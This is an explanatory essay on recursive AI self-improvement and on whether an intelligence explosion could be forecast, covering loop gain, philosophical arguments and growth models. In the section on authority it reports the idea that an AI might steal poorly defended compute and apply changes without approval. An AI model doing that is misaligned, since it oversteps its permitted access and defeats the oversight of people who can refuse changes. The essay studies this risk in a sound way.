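# When AI self-improvement becomes hard to forecast: the conditions and the evidence for each

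## What the claim says and the conditions it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress speeds itself up so much that what used to take years takes months or less. A feedback loop called recursive self-improvement would drive it, in which AI systems help improve AI, the improved systems help more, and the process repeats. Many people who expect an explosion also think nobody could forecast when it would begin or how it would unfold, but that is a separate claim and needs its own support.

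The classic statement of the claim comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that this "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

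The idea was already some years old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, cites a piece Good wrote in 1959 that contains it, and a 1951 prediction by Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The most concrete version is in Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. A note to that essay defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, so the claim is about speed and involves nothing infinite. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though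 he bet against it.

Good doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. A machine that "could design even better machines" might need ten years to produce a successor one per cent better than itself, and that successor might need twenty years for the next one per cent. Good's premises would all be true in that world, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Most of the later debate is about the size and speed of the improvements.

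### Who and what takes part in the loop

AI self-improvement can involve much more than the popular picture of a single program rewriting its own code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for cases where humans still do almost all of the work as well as cases where AI does all of it, and for systems that build a successor as well as systems that edit themselves. Suppose a model proposes a faster training method, engineers test it, managers assign the computing power ("compute"), and a data centre trains a new model that proposes a still better method. The feedback is still positive even though people carry out two of those steps. The improver, meaning whatever produces the improvements, here is the whole team of people, models and supporting software.

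Ord lists several ways AI could help improve itself. It could develop better chip designs or better ways of making chips. It could improve pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, or fine-tune its own weights, the learned numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. It could also rewrite its harness, the software around a model that supplies tools and instructions. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts these routes into three loops and estimates the delay in each. The software loop takes around three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, although fine-tuning is quicker. The chip technology loop takes many months, because manufacturers have to fit new techniques into their factories and then produce a stock of chips. The chip production loop takes years, because it requires building new factories.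 Ord calls the time it takes to complete a loop once the generation time.

The software loop gets most of the attention. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, in which AI can do all AI research. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. If this loop were enough on its own, with the stock of chips and human researchers held fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economic loop, in which automated research raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research.

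### Loop gain

Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. An idea presented to most minds produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, so the chain of ideas dies out. Turing called such minds subcritical and asked whether a machine could be supercritical. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returns to the pile and describes how its reaction depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The matching number for AI is the loop gain, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement triggers.

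The gain, *g*, is the further improvement that each unit of improvement yields. If researchers make one unit of improvement themselves, the improved system adds *g*, that improvement adds *g*², and so on, so the total is *S* = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … When *g* is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the total is finite. Everything after the 1 equals *gS*, so *S* = 1 + *gS*, which gives *S* = 1/(1 − *g*). The total is 2 for a gain of 0.5, 10 for 0.9, and 20 for 0.95. If the gain is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before and the total has no limit, and if it is above 1, every round adds more than the one before.

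The formula is tame at low values and very touchy near 1, as a small error in *g* makes plain:

| Estimated loop gain | Total improvement | Total if the true gain is 0.02 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 0.98 | 50 | no limit |

Climate scientists use the same formula. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, start with the roughly 1.2°C of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause without feedbacks, and multiply it by 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the combined strength of the feedbacks. They show that a small error in *f* changes the multiplier by roughly that error times the square of the multiplier. The error is therefore magnified about 9 times when the multiplier is 3, and would be magnified about 400 times if it were 20.

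Hannart et al. (2009) replied that, within the same simple framework, narrowing the spread of estimates for the feedbacks narrows the spread of the result almost in proportion. The two positions are compatible for small errors, because halving the error in *g* roughly halves the error in the total, but the remaining error is still magnified. Better measurement of an AI loop would therefore help, and it would help most if it settled whether the gain is above or below 1.

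That may be difficult early on. Three loops with gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 have totals of 3.4, 4.0 and 4.6 after three rounds, close enough that someone using a noisy measure of AI progress could confuse them. After fifty rounds, the totals are just under 10, 51 and about 1,280. Ord says that feedback loops in general are "exquisitely sensitive to fine differences" near their borderlines, whereas measurements of AI capability are rough.

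Loop gain measures growth per round, so the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, an AI loop with a gain slightly above 1 and rounds lasting several years might grow too slowly for anyone to call it an explosion.

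The sum also simplifies by keeping *g* the same from round to round. In practice, rising difficulty would lower *g* and better improvers might raise it, so economists and others use growth equations that let it vary.

### What "hard to forecast" can mean

A runaway process can be predictable, as Fermi's pile was. Because Fermi understood neutrons and uranium atoms, he could calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, and at the final adjustment he correctly announced that the reaction would now climb without levelling off. A process that is certain to fade can also be hard to predict. If a loop's gain lies somewhere between 0.92 and 0.98, the total improvement could be anything from 12.5 to 50 times the original improvement. So evidence that an explosion is likely is not yet evidence that it would be unpredictable, and people who call it unpredictable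 can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the numbers are too poorly known, in which case the natural remedy is more and better data. A forecaster could have the right model of the loop and still be unable to date anything, because the date depends on a gain and a generation time that nobody has measured well. Good's dates were loose in this way. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

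A deeper difficulty is that the right model may be unknown. Even precise measurements of today's loop gain would not show whether it will stay constant, fall or rise once AI systems pass the range observed so far. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule one out, since weak returns in one part of the range can be followed by strong returns in another. Yudkowsky also thinks we can't reach conclusions as exact as Fermi's, because nobody understands well how hard it is to improve a general AI system. He is more hopeful about answering the coarser question of whether such a process can go critical at all.

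Finally, people may mean that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will produce. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the 1962 essay he even declined to work out how the machines would communicate, because they would suggest the method themselves. Vinge pushed this idea furthest in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, making it a general limit on prediction. But someone who can't foresee what the machines will produce may still be able to forecast the timing reasonably well. Good was willing to guess at the year, much as a laboratory director can often say when a team will have a result without knowing what it will be.

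### The chain of conditions

For an explosion to happen, five conditions have to hold, and each depends on those before it: the improvements are real, they make the improver itself better, the gains outpace rising difficulty, the physical resources are available, and someone or something has the authority to apply the changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of catastrophic risk, sets out the rule that every step in an argument like this needs separate support, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the whole. If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. They are surely not independent (more efficient software, for instance, stretches a fixed supply of chips), so the figure only illustrates why confidence in one condition does not justify the same confidence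 in all five together.

An improvement is real if it makes AI systems better at actual work. A change that raises a test score without making the system more useful does not count, and a self-improvement loop built on such changes would stop in its first round. AI progress would then continue at the pace human researchers could manage.

An AI system can improve without getting better at AI research. Better speech recognition, for example, is valuable but does little to help design the next model. If AI speeds up research without becoming any better at it, progress runs at a fixed multiple of the old pace. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year, with many of the dangers people fear from an explosion, but without changing the shape of the curve. Forecasters could predict this progress by taking the old trend and rescaling the time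 axis.

The claim also depends on how quickly further advances become harder. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each advance may take more effort than the last, and the loop gain stays at 1 or above only if improvers get better quickly enough to compensate. Yudkowsky calls the alternative an "intelligence fizzle". If improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in, reinvesting the gains adds less and less, and the sequence converges very quickly. Progress would jump and then level off, and any further advance would have to come from outside the loop, at a steady rate if human effort were steady. Even if one loop is too weak on its own, however, several together may be strong enough. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. Forethought similarly argues that chip technology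 and chip production could sustain an explosion that software alone could not.

Self-improvement also requires chips, electricity, and compute for testing ideas as well as for training and running models. Yudkowsky's explosive scenario assumes an AI system that can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. If it has to wait, progress continues at about the rate at which builders finish factories and power stations, and forecasters can track that construction. Limits on time have a similar effect. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. He shows that once they reach a minimum, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate if each round multiplies it by a fixed factor, and linearly if each round adds a fixed amount.

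The remaining condition is authority, the recognised power to approve a change, assign compute, start a training run, buy equipment or put a new system into use. A manager, a committee or an AI system to which people have delegated it can hold this power. Finished improvements go unused until someone with authority approves them, so progress moves at the speed of approvals and halts if they stop. Good evidently foresaw this issue, since he wanted a single machine under United Nations control. Yudkowsky adds that an AI system pursuing a goal might work around an obstacle, for example by stealing poorly defended computing resources, whereas the uranium bricks in the nuclear pile do not push a control rod back out. Such a system could put changes into effect without authority, so this condition depends on whether the people who can refuse a change can also enforce their refusal.

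## Philosophical arguments about prediction and self-improvement

Philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers argued about self-improving machines decades before anyone could measure one. They disagreed about whether people could foresee anything once smarter-than-human minds existed, and whether a smarter mind would be correspondingly better at building its successor.

### The wall across the future

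Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued at a NASA symposium in 1993 that technology would soon create minds smarter than ours, whether through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. This would be "a point where our old models must be discarded". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each change has to be tested in the real world. Humans can simulate the possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals, and human experience would be a poor guide to what it did. Vinge said that science-fiction writers noticed the difficulty early because they had to invent detailed futures, and that they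 increasingly felt "an opaque wall" in front of them.

Vinge thought people could not predict what superhuman minds would do, or perhaps the day they would arrive, but he still forecast a period for their arrival. He expected them between 2005 and 2030, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily, and he listed signs of their approach, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. He also described a world in which they never arrive. In that world, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work, and people are left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought the trigger would surprise everyone, since researchers who were only adjusting a few settings might turn a dull system into a superhuman one.

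The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in the late 1990s that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arise, and that nobody can predict what follows. Bostrom doubted the third claim even if the first two are true. It is a very strong claim, because it makes knowledge of the later world impossible and would leave anyone who believed it with no reason to try to steer events. He thought some things were fairly predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and economic reasoning would apply if several competed. Since people will build the first one, a forecaster could also list the values its builders might plausibly give it and work out where each would lead. This assumes the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom admitted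 that they might make a serious mistake, and that even someone who knew the machine's goal might not be able to predict what a world arranged to serve it would look like.

The economist Robin Hanson, who collected comments from Bostrom and several others, thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible. Goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, but people can, and groups of people manage systems that no single person understands. Another contributor pointed out that predictions can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew the result, but the evidence strongly suggested that Clinton would win. Physics also makes some things impossible for any mind, however clever, such as signalling faster than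 light.

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and listed "intelligence explosion" and "prediction horizon" separately. Sandberg allows that some of the nine may imply others, but these two appear to be independent. In one model from the survey, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low start. People notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it, so the machine seems to make no progress for years and then surprises them by overtaking them, even though its progress never accelerated. An explosion that followed a well-understood law, by contrast, might be as easy to forecast as Fermi's pile.

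Another comment on Vinge disputed the explosion itself, on the grounds that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular and that there is always some resistance, because equipment fails, power runs out and the people left behind may be hostile. Suppose capability *x* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *x*², which takes it to infinity after 1 unit of time. If a drag of 0.5*x* is subtracted from that rate, *x* still reaches infinity, after about 1.4 units. If the drag is instead 0.001*x*³, which is tiny at first but eventually outgrows the growth term, *x* levels off at 1,000. So resistance prevents the infinity only if it grows faster than the growth term, and even then it may allow a thousandfold rise, which most people would call an explosion.

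### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky has often used chess to show how someone can foresee what a stronger mind will achieve without foreseeing how. Suppose a club player plays the world champion. A spectator who could predict the champion's every move could also play those moves, and would therefore be as good as the champion. Ordinary spectators can't do this, but they can be almost certain that the champion will win.

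The Elo system, which rates chess players from their past results, quantifies that confidence. A player with a lead of *d* rating points should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 1,400, roughly the gap between a modest club player and the champion, gives 0.9997.

The spectator relies on a long record of results and on knowing that the champion wants to win. A forecaster has neither for a new kind of AI system with unknown goals. The position must also be winnable. Even the best player can't force checkmate with only a king and a bishop against a lone king. Similarly, the prediction that a smarter AI system will find a way to build a still smarter one assumes that a way exists and is within reach. The spectator also can't predict whether the game will last 25 moves or 60. Likewise,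 a forecaster who was sure that an AI research system would reach its target might have very little idea when.

### The argument in numbered premises

Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) sets out Good's argument in steps so that a critic can identify the one they reject. It uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

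1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true.

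For premise 1, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Premise 2 depends on how people first build AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so a system built that way should soon have a more intelligent successor. This reasoning doesn't apply to brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original.

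Premise 3 describes the explosion itself. If each system, starting with the first that is more intelligent than its creator, can build a successor that improves on it by as large a factor as it improved on its own creator, the line of systems eventually reaches AI++. This step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. With a 10% improvement in every generation, the line passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the improvements shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement then never exceeds about 21%. In terms of loop gain, the thesis requires a gain of at least 1, and the shrinking line has a gain of 0.5.

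A weaker thesis would be enough, one that holds for a single family of designs and only until superintelligence is reached. Chalmers shows that the thesis could also be about an ability other than intelligence. Any self-amplifying ability, such as programming, will do, as long as the abilities people care about grow with it. Such growth is plausible for some kinds of reasoning but much less so for wisdom. Whether the argument works also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles each time, while its logarithm rises by equal steps. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, so the measure has to stay close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

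The argument for premise 3 doesn't show how fast intelligence would rise. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines shorten the design cycle. If the first cycle takes two years and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. But intelligence could also keep rising through cycles of constant length. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own.

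Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle to self-amplification. But he thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to stop an explosion, because people or the AI+ systems may choose not to build successors. The proportionality thesis drew surprisingly little criticism at first. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his original paper and was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis.

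### Whether the growth could last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues at length against the thesis that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such a large claim starts out improbable, so its defenders need unusually strong evidence, and that Chalmers offers little. Chalmers's main example is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries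 were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow down. Ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up, and even a more capable researcher is left with the harder ones. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit, but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast. Energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits too, and rapid growth is often temporary. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but United Nations projections from 2019 have it levelling off at around 11 billion.

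These are good reasons to doubt growth across many orders of magnitude, but weaker reasons to doubt a shorter explosion. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a great threat to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it, and faces weaker objections. It also defends the strong growth assumptions with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth should occur.

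The fishing argument also leaves out growth in research effort. Chipmakers kept improving hardware for decades by spending more on research as each improvement became harder to find. In a self-improvement loop, better AI systems would supply the extra research.

Thorstad argues, finally, that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear improvement. The chess result is weaker evidence for his claim than it seems, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point Elo gain multiplies a player's ratio of points scored to points conceded by ten, so linear growth in Elo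 is exponential growth in that ratio. The same games can therefore support Thorstad or Chalmers, depending on the scale. A better test of the proportionality thesis would measure how much an improved system speeds up the next improvement, which chess results can't show.

### Strong returns or rising resistance

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) considers a system that supplies optimisation power in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects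 cancel and intelligence grows at a nearly constant speed, without an explosion.

Hanson thought the history of engineering suggested that problems get harder as fast as engineers become more capable. Decades of better computers made chip designers much more capable, but chips did not improve any faster because the design problems grew harder at the same time. People who expect an intelligence explosion tend to imagine an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter again and again, and to assume that the task never gets harder. Bostrom suggested instead that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, may fall as systems improve. He supposed that roughly constant effort had been doubling their capacity every 18 months. Thorstad answers that the research effort behind chips had risen eighteenfold.

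Yudkowsky (2013) cites human evolution as evidence of strong returns. Natural selection has no foresight, and it didn't get better at designing brains as our ancestors became more intelligent. Yet in only a few million years it produced brains three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with no sign that each step needed vastly more search than the one before. In Bostrom's terms, effort was roughly constant while intelligence kept rising, so recalcitrance can't have been rising steeply. If the brains had also been improving themselves, effort would have grown too, and progress would have accelerated.

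This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers a long series of improvements, but it can be disputed. Competition between early humans may have strengthened selection for intelligence over time, in which case the effort wasn't constant. Much of our success may also come from language and the spread of inventions, which Hanson emphasised, rather than from better brains. And the evidence stops at the human level, so we can infer little from it about how difficult the next steps would be.

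Benthall tries to show that resistance to self-improvement would be high by examining prediction, an ability that any intelligent system needs. An ideal predictor follows Bayes's rule, giving each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior, and adjusting it according to how well the hypothesis fits the data. Such a system can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose a better prior without learning something from the world. It can also improve by getting better data, but it must collect that data from outside, at a speed that depends on its surroundings. A system that could only work on its own code would therefore run out of improvements.

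Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument". Exact calculation on hard problems is far beyond any real computer, so today's algorithms may be very far from the ideal. AI developers also run experiments and buy chips, so their systems aren't confined to their own code. The argument is most useful as a reason to think that self-improvement will depend on physical resources. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a similar argument from Anderson and Lawrence, who hold that the complexity of the environment limits how well anything can predict it, and therefore how intelligent anything can become. Such a limit may well exist, but people could be very far below it.

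### The form of the gains and their size

Arguments like these can establish which premises an explosion needs, sometimes exactly. For the extreme case in which capability becomes infinite, Ord proves that a process that advances in generations gets there in a finite time if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. But conditions of this kind leave out the size of the gains, and the size can matter more than whether there is a limit:

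| Improvement in each generation | Limit on the total | Generations needed to reach 50 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | none | 42 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | none | about 60,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 times | never |
| 400%, 200%, 100%, 50%, … | about 72 times | 5 |

The series in the second row has no limit, but in practice it would look like stagnation. The gains in the last row halve each time, as in Chalmers's example of failure, but they start so high that capability still grows fiftyfold in five generations. The middle two rows begin identically but differ in how quickly the gains shrink, which researchers can learn only by measuring it.

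## What growth models say about timing

Most of the recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation for the pace of research that economists had long before anyone applied it to AI. In this equation, the loop gain can change as technology advances.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair an older theory. In that theory a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. The history of industrialised economies contradicted this. Jones's replacement was

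d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

where *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* the speed at which it rises, *L* the number of researchers and *δ* their productivity. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If *λ* is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". If *β* is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once *A* has doubled.

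With a fixed number of researchers, *A* keeps rising but its percentage growth falls towards zero, so steady growth needs a growing workforce. If the number of researchers rises by *n* per cent a year, technology eventually grows by *λ*/*β* times *n* per cent a year. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 2, for example, a workforce growing at 4% gives technology growth of 2%. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the research returns, *r*, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that *r* is central to the long-run behaviour of any growth model built on this equation.

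Now suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and let *A* be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much research work it does per unit of compute. An amount of compute *C* then supplies labour *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = *k* × *A*^*p*

with *k* = *δC*^*λ* and *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. If the stock of chips stays fixed, so does *k*. Better software now has two opposite effects. It makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers the growth exponent *p* by *β*, and it supplies more researchers to look for it, which raises *p* by *λ*.

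The numbers *p* and *r* differ, but they cross 1 together. The exponent *p* is above 1 when *λ* is greater than *β*, which is also when *λ*/*β* is above 1. Elsewhere they come apart, because *p* = 1 + *λ*(1 − 1/*r*). An *r* of 2 gives a *p* of 1.5 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, but 1.25 if *λ* is 0.5. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and *λ* also affects how sharply. (Readers of Ord should know that his *r* is the exponent *p*.)

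Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The threshold is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

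If no research effort is duplicated, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought supposes that software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and efficiency still rises about thirtyfold within a year. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings before the end of the third month. Self-improvement can therefore begin with a very fast year even when *r* is below the threshold of 1 and progress is slowing.

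All of this concerns efficiency. Ord points out that the result is strictly a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models capability and efficiency as separate feedback channels.

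### The blow-up time

When *p* is above 1, the equation takes *A* to infinity at a definite date. At level *A* the speed is *kA*^*p*, so a small step d*A* takes a time of d*A*/(*kA*^*p*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives the blow-up time:

*t** = *A*₀^(1−*p*) / (*k*(*p* − 1))

With *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = 1 per year, *A* would multiply by about 2.7 in the first year if its growth rate stayed constant. The same method gives the time *A* takes to reach any finite level.

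| Growth exponent *p* | Years to 10 times the start | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 1,000,000 times | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 29.8 | none |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | none |
| 1.05 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5 years |

The last column shows why people say an explosion can't be dated. An estimate of 1.1 for *p*, give or take 0.05, puts the blow-up anywhere from 6.7 to 20 years away. With a margin of 0.1, the range is five years to never. Errors in the current growth rate matter much less. The time to blow-up is 1 divided by the product of that rate and *p* − 1, so a 10% error in the rate changes it by only about 10%.

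Across the table's three values of *p* above 1, the blow-up time varies fourfold, but the time to a thousandfold improvement varies only from 3.7 to 5.8 years, and plain exponential growth takes 6.9. A rough value of *p* is therefore enough to forecast when AI research will be a thousand times as efficient. However, the first tenfold improvement takes about two years whichever value is right, so early progress is poor evidence about the value of *p*.

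Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He interprets the time at which a growth model reaches infinity as physicists often interpret a singularity, as a sign that something the model leaves out must become dominant before then.

### Fast growth that never blows up

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If *A* grows at speed *f*(*A*), the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all the small times d*A*/*f*(*A*), and that sum can be infinite even when *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. This distinction is easy to miss in the many published models that use the power law *A*^*p*, because any value of *p* above 1 makes growth faster than exponential and also makes *A* reach infinity in finite time.

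His simplest example is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*. This could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log *A*, because they benefit a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to the ones that reach infinity, because he found it hard to believe that anything in a finite world could do so.

Growth that never becomes infinite in finite time can outpace growth that does for years. Consider two processes that both start at 2, one growing at a yearly rate of *A* log *A*, using the natural logarithm, and the other at *A*^1.1. After one year they have reached 6.6 and 6.2. After three years the first has passed a million and the second has reached 97. The second becomes infinite after 9.3 years, but it stays behind the first until just before then. Whether the curve has a vertical asymptote therefore matters little for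 forecasts of the next few years.

In a continuous model, the range of equations that behave like *A* log *A* is narrow, and a little duplicated effort or fishing out would push a process out of it. But AI improvement comes in rounds, and the range is much wider in models that include this. Suppose each round takes one year and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous equation with the same *A*² would reach infinity at the end of the first year, when the sequence has only reached 2. This is because continuous growth compounds at every instant, whereas an improvement made during a round doesn't speed up growth until the round ends. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many fit before any date and each adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite however large the gains become.

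### Generation time and Ord's theorem

A blow-up requires the rounds to get shorter. By Ord's theorem, it happens exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any date, so *A* is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, *A* stays bounded even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every finite level before then.

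Both conditions must hold for a blow-up. Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years. The total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit, so there is no blow-up even if each round multiplies *A* by an enormous number. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*² years, all the rounds fit into about 1.64 years, and a blow-up follows even if each round adds the same small amount. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed a version of this in his own models, in which machines produce a singularity if they speed up in proportion to *n*² but not if they speed up in proportion to *n*. The rounds in the 1/*n* series still come quickly by ordinary standards, with more than 12,000 in the first ten years.

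Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is how long *A* takes to double. A loop that doubles *A* every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but its generation time is half as long. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, every round lasts a year, but the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2. A forecaster who plotted those doubling times would probably predict a blow-up, which doesn't happen because the rounds never get shorter. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks that can be checked automatically.

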